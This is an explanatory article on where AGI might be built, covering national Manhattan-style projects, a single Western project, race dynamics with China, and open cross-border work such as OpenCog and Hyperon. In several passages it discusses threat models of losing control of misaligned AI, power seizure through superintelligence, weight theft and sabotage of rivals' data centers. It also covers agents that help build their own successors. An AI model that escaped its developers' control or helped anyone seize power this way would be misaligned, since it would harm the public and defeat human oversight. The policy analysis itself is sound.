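# Where AGI might be developed: one country, a joint project or open work across borders

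## What it means to ask where AGI will be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses a slightly stricter definition, under which AGI would equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Under either definition, AGI could come from a single country, a joint project of several governments, or open work spread across much of the world.

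The place where AGI is built matters mostly because of who has authority there. A government can regulate, fund, inspect or take over a project on its own soil, but it has far less control over one abroad. If the work is spread across countries, it is less clear that anyone has such control, which some people find reassuring and others find alarming.

### Models, weights and openness

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The finished weights are the valuable part because whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Training also takes compute, meaning computing power and the chips and data centers that supply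 it. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given time.

A developer can keep a model's weights private and sell access through its own service, which makes the model closed, or put them online for anyone to download, which makes it open-weight. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but releasing the weights alone does not meet the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, a body that sets standards for open software. Its definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. For that, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

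There are several degrees of openness between a service behind a company's website and a model that outsiders could rebuild. The table is based on a longer scale by Bengio and colleagues. The last example in the table, a model from the research institute Ai2, comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
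| Access through an app or website | Use the product | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through a programming interface | Build the model into their own software | Claude 4 |
| Weights | Download, run and alter the model | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made it | BLOOM |
| Weights, data and code, without such limits | Rebuild it and use it for anything | OLMo |

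The labels are not settled. The Open Source Initiative accepts a thorough description of the training data when the data themselves are private, and critics dispute that choice. Bengio and colleagues call OpenAI's gpt-oss models open-weight, while *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* calls them only "partially open". Commercial motives add to the confusion. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language-model projects, describes "openwashing", which means marketing a model as open source while its license restricts what people may do with it.

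*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that an owner can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An AGI with open weights would therefore have a place of origin but no fixed location after its release.

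### Four meanings of "distributed"

Much of the disagreement over "distributed" AI development arises because the word has four meanings. It can mean that the work happens in many countries, that many organizations do it, that the public has access to the results, or that the computers are in many places. A project can have any one of these properties without the others.

In 2020, DeepMind operated in four countries but was a single company owned by Google. The United States, by contrast, had dozens of separate AGI projects under one national government. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, was a consortium of research institutions in 19 countries, so it was spread across both organizations and borders. But it gave out its code only on request, so it was not distributed in the sense of being open to the public.

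Almost all large-scale training is distributed in a weak sense. Bengio and colleagues define distributed compute as many processors, servers or data centers sharing one job, which includes a single building full of chips. Decentralized training is a stronger and more contested idea, in which the machines are far apart and linked by ordinary network connections. It would not by itself reduce anyone's control, because a company could split a training run among ten data centers on three continents, own all ten, and publish nothing.

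An open-weight model that one company trains in one data center causes the most confusion. After release, people in every country can run it, adapt it to their own language and remove its safeguards, so public access to it is about as distributed as it can be. But its development was fully centralized, since one firm chose the data and the training goals, decided when to publish, and worked under one government that could have forbidden it.

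Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread the power to use, develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. But they concede substantial limits on development. Nobody can reproduce the full training from weights alone, without the data and code, and serving the largest open models or fine-tuning them (training them further to adapt them) takes a lot of compute and expertise. People who download a model can improve it, sometimes a great deal. If the company stops releasing weights, they keep the version they have but have to find the means to make a successor themselves.

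### A forecast and a judgment

A forecast of where AGI will be built rests on evidence about chips, money, researchers, laws and secrecy. A judgment about where it would best be built also depends on what a person fears most and whom they trust. Someone may therefore expect an American company to build AGI first and regret it, or favor a joint project of many governments while giving it almost no chance.

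People confuse the question of where AGI will be built with the question of where it should be built. An argument that only a very rich company can afford AGI easily turns into an argument that a very rich company ought to have it, and hope for an open project easily turns into confidence that it will win. The two questions are also connected, because a proposal loses much of its appeal if nobody could carry it out. Governments also act on their judgments about where AGI should be built, which changes what a forecaster should expect.

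Both kinds of claim were made well before the present models. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) reviews some of them. In 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel forecast that AGI could come from either China or the West. In 2017 he judged open-source development preferable to development by large corporations, which in his view concentrate wealth and bend government policy in their own favor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the same year that open-source development could be more dangerous, since everyone would have the same code and the race to finish would become closer.

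An early survey, described in AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, asked AGI researchers how probable a strongly negative outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI were created by an open-source project, the US military, or a private software company. Respondents could therefore give an opinion on which creator would be worst without predicting who would build AGI first. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the experts' views diverged, especially on open-source and military development.

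### Two counts of AGI projects

For a long time, this debate went on with very little information about who was trying to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first systematic attempt to identify every active project. It came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization. Baum went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and added keyword searches and his own knowledge. For each project, he recorded the type of institution, whether the project published source code, any military connections, the countries involved, its stated goals, its attention to safety, and its size.

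He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in the US, and almost all, including all the larger ones, were in the US or an allied country. Most projects published source code. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary concluded that the concentration in allied countries would make public policy on AGI much easier, but that open code would let anyone anywhere take part.

Three years later Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey with a wider search. They added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with suggestions from readers of the first survey. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. They also recounted 2017 using the new searches, which showed that most of the apparent growth since then came from the wider search.

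| | 2017, original set | 2017, recount | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries leading at least one project | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Countries with any part in a project | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Projects with source code online | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Projects of about five people or fewer | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Projects of about 50 people or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 24 were already active in 2017. The field had hardly changed, but the first search had missed many of the smallest projects.

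The survey's results depend partly on its coding rules. It counted a project as active if there was any public sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, even if the project had disbanded by the time of the survey. A project's lead country was the one where its leadership was based, and other countries counted as partners only if the collaboration was formal and substantial. If co-authoring papers had been enough, the list would also have included Mexico, Morocco and Zimbabwe. The 37 countries therefore include 14 that led no project, among them Germany and Israel.

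Under these rules, the US led 32 of the 72 projects, China five and Britain four. Twenty projects were multinational, and six of those operated in both the US and China, which Fitzgerald and colleagues took as a sign of more cooperation than rivalry. Thirty-three projects had some source code online, five more would share it on request, and the researchers found none for the other 34. Any code related to a project's AGI work counted, and publishing code is different from releasing the weights of a powerful trained model, so these counts are weak evidence of openness as the term is used now.

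Fitzgerald and colleagues treated their count of 72 projects as a lower bound. They used only public information, so they would have missed a secret military program or a company that had not yet announced itself. Six projects on their list were already active in 2017 but had no public presence then, and the researchers guessed that about as many were hidden in 2020. They also searched almost entirely in English, which makes their figure for China especially hard to trust.

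Even a more complete list would have been a poor guide to where AGI might come from, because a tally by country gives every project the same weight. The largest project had more than 100 times the personnel of the smallest, and some were one person's hobby. AGI Brain, a small project in Iran with no institution behind it, counted as much as DeepMind. Weighting by staff would have reduced the map from 37 countries to a few cities, since only four projects in the world had about 50 or more full-time staff: DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, and the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, both in Lausanne.

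Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that even staff numbers were a rough proxy for the ability to build AGI. The larger problem was that they left out groups working only on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, unless those groups said they were aiming at AGI. There were too many such groups to examine one by one, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if it could, the picture would look substantially different. Every leading general-purpose model now uses deep learning, so the surveys' method excluded much of the work that turned out to matter most.

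In its review of earlier thinking, the 2020 survey still assumed that AGI could come from anywhere with enough research talent and "modest computing resources". By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars and required tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. A lone programmer can still adapt an open-weight model, but the competition to train new frontier models is now among rich companies and the states that can supply or restrain them.

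### Four positions

Four positions on where AGI should be built recur in the debate, and each usually comes with a forecast. Some people want one country, most often the United States with its allies, to build it first and keep its lead. Others, such as Goertzel, who led the open projects OpenCog and SingularityNET, want development to stay open and cross borders so that no state or company owns the result. A third group wants governments to build AGI in a joint international project. A fourth group cares less about which country AGI is built in than about how many developers there are, and wants only a few, with their research under guard.

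## The case for one leading country

The best-known case for having one country build AGI first is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead, with democratic allies, and to stay so far ahead of China that it can slow down without losing its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both writers and argues that a race for this kind of advantage would defeat its own purpose.

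### How a small lead could become decisive

Most of the argument is about what might follow AGI. An AI that could do everything a human researcher does could also do AI research, and its owner could run an enormous number of copies. Aschenbrenner imagines a hundred million such systems making a decade's progress in a year. He expects this process, known as an intelligence explosion, to produce superintelligence, or AI far smarter than any person, by 2030.

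During an intelligence explosion, a small head start would become a large lead in ability. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops and tanks roughly matched the American-led coalition's in number. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's. He thinks a few months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

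He does not think nuclear weapons would protect the country that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

The rest of the case depends heavily on this step, and nobody can test it in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. It also cites skeptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. Katzke and Futerman add that if AI strengthened armies gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere, so a lead is likely to become decisive only if the jump is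 sudden.

### Time for safety work

A country that is well ahead can pause without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner suggests the US might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It could do either with a two-year lead, but he thinks that if the lead were only two months, the US would keep going despite any warning signs because it feared China.

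He has little faith in a treaty that would let both sides slow down. If a few months' lead decides everything, a country could sign, start a secret crash program, and win before anyone reacted. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. In his plan, the US would wait until it was certain to win, then promise China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses.

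A lead would let a country pause, but its government would still have to choose to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about alignment. They also find it unclear how the later deal would work, since China would have to refrain from attacking while the US approached superintelligence, and then accept American terms.

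### Secrets that are easier to guard

A lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that both a model's weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training more efficient, need protection. The weights are only a large file. If China copied the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. He expects the secrets behind AGI to be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, and a researcher could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation. When he wrote, thousands of people at the leading companies had access to such secrets, although he guessed that only a few dozen needed the key details of any given secret.

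According to one security expert, China could probably steal a company's model weights if it made that its top priority, even if the company made an all-out effort to protect them. Bringing the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. Data centers would be cut off from outside networks, researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, and the state would vet them as it vets people who handle nuclear secrets. It is hard to imagine many competing companies operating this way, so the argument from secrecy favors a single project, or very few.

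AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the necessary level of security as "never seen before". *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, warns that protection against states would greatly slow research, including safety research. Aschenbrenner accepts some delay because he would rather America move at 90% of full speed and keep its lead than move at full speed and have everything stolen. The Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, gives some reason to doubt that such security would hold, because it leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman mention that leak and add that putting everything in a few places would let an enemy stop the project with a single attack.

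### The leader's political system

Finally, Aschenbrenner argues that the leading country should be a democracy. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to obey, but a dictator with superintelligence could replace them with machines that always obey, and could use AI to check every citizen for signs of dissent. Such a regime might last forever. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy because he does not know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

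This step supports American leadership only if America stays democratic after it wins. Katzke and Futerman object that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. He trusts those institutions more than the board of a startup. But his own description of dictatorship weakens this reply, since officers' refusals would matter much less once machines did the fighting.

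### Proposals for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China, sent Congress an annual report with 32 recommendations. The first, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the commission as well respected in Washington. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission had called for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

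Aschenbrenner presents a national project mainly as a forecast. In *The Project*, he predicts that the US will have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials who come to believe in AGI will not leave such a weapon to startups. The leading companies might form a joint venture with the government and work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, though he does not expect outright nationalization. A few hundred core researchers would work in a secure location. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including some non-democracies, could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

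Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a legal way for the US government to centralize AGI development. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. The government could take the necessary computing power for itself, which would in effect ban large training runs elsewhere without requiring it to buy any companies, though lawyers dispute whether the act allows this. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralize development. If it did, she would want a board with legal power to block the training of new models, and leaders who remained willing to abandon the race if the AI proved impossible to control. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including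 special forces operators and constitutional lawyers, warns that even setting up and securing such a project would be difficult.

So far, the US government has talked about a race more consistently than it has pursued one. It called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Donald Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But it has also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US is not consistently racing, and they do not yet see secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race.

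### Is China racing too?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner claimed that China's leaders would make an extraordinary effort to reach AGI once they understood what was at stake, but not that they were already racing. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China was still not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the US to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the US created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. As counterevidence, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

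According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists emphasize "asymmetric strategic stability", in which the great powers remain vulnerable to one another. An American superintelligence that could disable China's nuclear weapons would end that balance. The first three steps of Aschenbrenner's argument would apply equally well to China. A Chinese official who believed that a few months' lead could be decisive would want China to have that lead, and American talk of superiority would make the official want it more.

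### Should the West have only one project?

One country can lead without merging its companies. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether it should merge them. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define centralization as only one project in the West, in practice the US, doing the main training of the most advanced models. They compare this with several well-regulated projects, looking at racing, the concentration of power, and the security of model weights.

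A single project would have no Western competitors, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. This benefit would probably be modest, because regulation could also restrain competing companies and competition sometimes helps safety. Companies examine each other's models and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on racing with China is less obvious. Pooling all the West's chips could speed up American development, which could reduce racing by giving the US a longer lead. If the US is six months ahead and pooling extends that to a year, it could pause for six months at the most dangerous point, when AI is about to surpass people, and still be six months ahead.

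Several things could cancel that gain. China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so more efficiently than the US. It might also try harder to steal model weights, or try to slow the US down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A single project might be slow in any case, because it would have more bureaucracy and fewer independent teams trying new ideas. Even if the lead grew, a government that had created the project to beat China could find it politically hard to stop.

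Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outside experts would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have no competitors to force it to sell its best AI, so everyone else would have less access. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay close attention to one project but not to five. Laws could limit the project or require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a government can repeal a law more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

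A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and more help from the state in defending them. It would also be a more attractive target, and an enemy might attack earlier, before the defenses were ready. Forethought's essay therefore suggests that centralization would do more to stop weaker thieves, such as terrorist groups, than to stop China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive.

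Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance. In their view, power would become extremely concentrated, which would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely, and they have seen no plan that would stop such a powerful project from ignoring the limits on it. They doubt that the benefits would make up for this, because China would probably speed up and the US government could secure and regulate several projects. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many others who study the question, and they acknowledge that a higher estimate could change their answer.

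They also reject Aschenbrenner's view that a government project is inevitable, at least one that merges the developers into a single project. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support two. The government can also be closely involved through defense contracts without merging the developers.

### What readers replied

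Several readers thought that Hadshar and Davidson undervalued a single project. One compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of five independent projects would do so is about 41%. Real projects copy one another's methods, so their failures would not be independent and the difference in risk between one project and five would be smaller. Other readers said that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another pointed out that the concentration of human power matters only if people stay in control of AI.

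In a different reply, a reader argued that the most important effect of centralization would be to slow progress a great deal. The Manhattan Project is a weak counterexample because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before it began, so it created a field rather than merging existing efforts. The reader instead compared AGI with nuclear fusion, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s and progress stalled after the field centralized. Someone else answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, and that this difficulty may have caused the centralization. If the first reader is right, a single project would give everyone more time for safety work, but it would also shrink the lead over China that was supposed to justify it.

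One of the essay's two writers argued in the discussion that having several developers also gives more chances for one of them to get safety right. A company that showed how to build AGI safely and profitably would leave the others with no excuse. The writer later said two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

### Would a national push provoke its rivals?

Katzke and Futerman make a more basic objection. They grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

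If China believed that an American project would end its ability to deter an attack, it would have reason to stop the project by force. The risk of war would be high except in three cases. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the US would have no race with China to win. The US might keep its progress secret, but its huge data centers and power use would be visible. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Spying adds to the problem for the US, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the results and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal them.

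Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and they do not conclude that it is unavoidable. The table gives their example, with the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. Their own table swaps the two unequal outcomes, which would make holding back the better choice in every case. The version here follows their definition instead.

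| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, the US does best to hold back if it thinks China has more than a 1 in 9 chance of doing the same. At exactly 1 in 9, holding back is worth 10 × 1/9 and racing is worth 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 8/9, both about 1.1. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centers, but concede that this may change if developers can spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

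Aschenbrenner would dispute these numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the US would hold back only if it thought there was at least an even chance that China would too. If it were worth more than 10, the US would race whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides disagree largely about how good it would be to win alone. Someone who expects the winner to control its AI and protect its own freedom will value victory highly. Katzke and Futerman value it little because they think the winner would first have to avoid a war, then keep control of the AI, and then remain a democracy.

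*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack can deter countries from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on its data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence.

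The main answer to both arguments is that rivals might not attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a program, and bombing data centers could be suicidal because both the US and China have nuclear weapons. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and they seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over something that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argue that mutual sabotage probably would not work. But an attack is still possible. The US risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

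## The case for open development across borders

A national AGI project would create something for rivals to steal, sabotage or fight over. Advocates of open development would prefer no government or company to have exclusive control of AGI. They want people in many countries to be able to read the design, criticize it and help build it.

### Why Hibbard opposed secrecy

Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) is an early version of this case. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, shared the common fear that machines would turn against people, but he also feared that AI would let a small group rule everyone else. He argued that superintelligent machines would do every job better than people could. Under present laws, their owners would become very rich and most other people would have no way to earn a living. Those who could afford artificial extensions to their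 brains might use languages that nobody else understood, which would shut everyone else out of politics.

Hibbard's main argument is that transparency helps prevent corruption. Elected officials and company directors make decisions on behalf of other people, and some put their own interests first. This is harder to do when the people they represent can see what they are doing. Hibbard thinks that whoever designs or pays for superhuman AI is making decisions for all of humanity and faces an extreme temptation to abuse that position, so humanity should be able to see the design.

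Hibbard also wanted as many people as possible to look for errors. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to people while it improved itself. Hibbard doubted such a proof was possible, since an AI has to carry out its intentions in a physical world that no proof can fully cover. He thought the next best protection was to let anyone examine the design. If someone did find a proof, it too would need to be open to examination, because mistakes in proposed proofs are often found only after publication.

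Hibbard was encouraged by his own experience of releasing Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source in 1989. The problems he had feared never appeared, and users were generous and helpful. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it is weak evidence about AGI because Vis5D could not have been used to take over the world.

He conceded that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AI, but argued that well-meaning people would build better AI first and use it to stop them. He expected progress to be gradual, with perhaps years or decades between human-level AI and an intelligence explosion, and he thought democratic governments had the resources to win a race based on an open design. He rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, which governments have arguably been right to keep secret. He argued that rulers gain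 little from using such weapons, because they would destroy wealth and lose their legitimacy, whereas a small group with sole control of a superintelligence could use it selfishly without destroying anything and prevent anyone else from building one.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, added that the first human-level AI would need large computing resources. If so, a terrorist group could read the design but not run it. Most of the people openness is supposed to protect could not run it either, though they could still inspect the design and object to it.

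Hibbard thought AGI would very likely appear first in a liberal democracy, and he wanted that country's public to control it. His argument therefore does not require AGI to be built in many countries. He could have accepted American leadership, but not the closed facilities and secrecy that Aschenbrenner recommends.

### Goertzel and Pitt's reasons for openness

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), who were working on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, made a broader case in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They express "a strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints, and have more faith in the collective intelligence of many people. Linus's law applies this idea to software, holding that if enough people look at a program, someone will find each error easily. Outside experts can criticize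 the general theory behind a closed project, but they cannot find specific flaws in a design they have never seen.

Goertzel and Pitt also doubt that secrecy works. Someone might corrupt the leaders of a secret group, outsiders might seize its work by force, or a member might defect for money or power. They conclude that no group should be trusted when it says it is immune to such failures. Aschenbrenner has an equally low opinion of security at today's AI companies, but he concludes that they need to make it much stronger.

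They thought a worldwide ban was unlikely. Once AGI was clearly possible, countries that ignored a ban would gain an advantage, and the work might move to governments with little concern for ethics. They did not think anyone could guarantee a good outcome, so they looked for ways to make one more likely.

Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that their reasons are "qualitative" and that there are qualitative arguments on the other side, such as the risk that terrorists could copy an open AGI project and turn it into something very destructive. They are somewhat reassured that terrorists make little use of the dangerous technical knowledge already available to them, apparently because the people who join such groups seldom have the skills to turn it into working systems. But they admit that nobody knows how strong this protection is. This protection would become much weaker if an AI could supply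 the missing skills.

### The proposals that depend on participation

A closed company could adopt most of the nine proposals, such as giving an AGI stable goals and teaching it ethics in stages. Three others depend on many people or many AGIs taking part, and a fourth concerns timing.

One proposal is to connect AGI closely to the "Global Brain", the combined system of people, computers and communication networks. Many people could then train an AGI in ethics at the same time, for example by responding to its behavior as a character in an online game. It could also learn about human values from social media, Wikipedia and direct questions. Goertzel and Pitt mention a small precedent for public participation online, a wiki where the New Zealand police let people help draft a new policing law in 2007.

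Collecting opinions is not enough when people disagree, so Goertzel and Pitt propose building consensus between opposing views. They want a blend that keeps the most important parts of each view, rather than an average of people's values, and everyone has to agree that enough of their view has survived. Their model is a method used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents worked through possible futures together in detail. They recognize that the internet often does the reverse by sorting people into like-minded groups and rewarding short, angry messages. They hoped for new technology that would encourage long conversations between people who disagree, but it would have to exist before the first powerful AGI.

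They also propose a community of AGIs with similar ethics and roughly equal power. If one began to behave badly, the others could correct it. This would work best if the AGIs could read one another's thoughts, which favors designs that store knowledge explicitly. The arrangement would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest while its values changed. Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion close to this, so the proposal offers the least protection in the scenario that worries him most.

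Goertzel and Pitt proposed developing AGI early. The same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on later ones, which would give research on ethics time to keep up. This advice is now largely out of date, since developers already have the faster hardware.

### OpenCog in Hong Kong and Addis Ababa

Goertzel had wanted decentralized AI since the 1990s. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), he announced in 1995 that he would one day run for US president as a "decentralizationist". In the late 1990s he worked on Webmind, which was meant to spread an AI's parts across the internet, but the technology was not yet good enough. In 2008 he and his colleagues released large parts of a later system as OpenCog. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute helped found the project but later preferred closed development.

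Unlike a large language model, OpenCog is built around the Atomspace, a network of linked pieces of knowledge. Several kinds of AI, including logical reasoning and a method that evolves computer programs, work on this same network and are supposed to help one another when one gets stuck. Outside contributors improved OpenCog considerably. Linas Vepstas, for example, wrote a tool for finding patterns in the Atomspace, and the tool grew into a programming system of its own.

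Much of the work took place outside the United States. OpenCog (2011) described a project at Hong Kong Polytechnic University to build a simple AGI that would operate in a video game. The Hong Kong government paid 90% of the cost. The developers planned to release the AGI as an open-source toolkit.

In 2013 Goertzel and Getnet Aseffa founded iCog Labs in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The lab paired its first programmers with experienced OpenCog developers, mostly in Hong Kong, and two of the Ethiopians moved to the Hong Kong team in 2014. On the lab's website, Hruy Tsegaye describes how visiting developers from Hong Kong and Seattle spent a week teaching the Addis Ababa team and arguing with them about AGI. The lab now has more than 200 experts and a second office in Dubai, and it develops parts of OpenCog's successor, Hyperon.

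These teams show that people far from the main centers of AI can contribute to an open project, but that the project still needs a sponsor, which in Hong Kong was a government.

### What Goertzel promised and delivered

By about 2020 OpenCog had become hard to use and too slow for large-scale work, especially when combined with neural networks. Its developers started again almost from scratch with Hyperon. Hyperon can run on infrastructure from SingularityNET, a platform that Goertzel founded for AI services without a central owner. SingularityNET and the companies Fetch.ai and CUDOS form the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance.

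In 2024 Goertzel forecast that an early AGI framework would be ready in 2025. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1, an early test version, and a developers' version of ASI:Chain, a blockchain (a shared record that many computers maintain together) for AI systems. The forecast came true if he meant software with which people could try to build AGI, but not if he meant an early AGI. Goertzel said the framework still needed work.

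The first Hyperon product that the public could easily talk to was an AI agent called OmegaClaw. Goertzel explains in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* that an ordinary language model handles the conversation, and a thin layer of Hyperon adds memory and reasoning. He was impressed when one of these agents found a weakness in his mathematical paper about honesty, but he calls OmegaClaw "definitely not human-level AGI yet". He had written the paper with a great deal of help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and some from Claude and Gemini, so his open project was already benefiting from closed models.

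In the summer of 2026, Goertzel proposed in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that teams of OmegaClaw agents help build their successors by adding one ability at a time and keeping it if the system improved. While planning this, he and his colleagues realized they did not yet have tests to show whether a change had brought the system closer to general intelligence. In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, he gave 2029 as his date for AGI.

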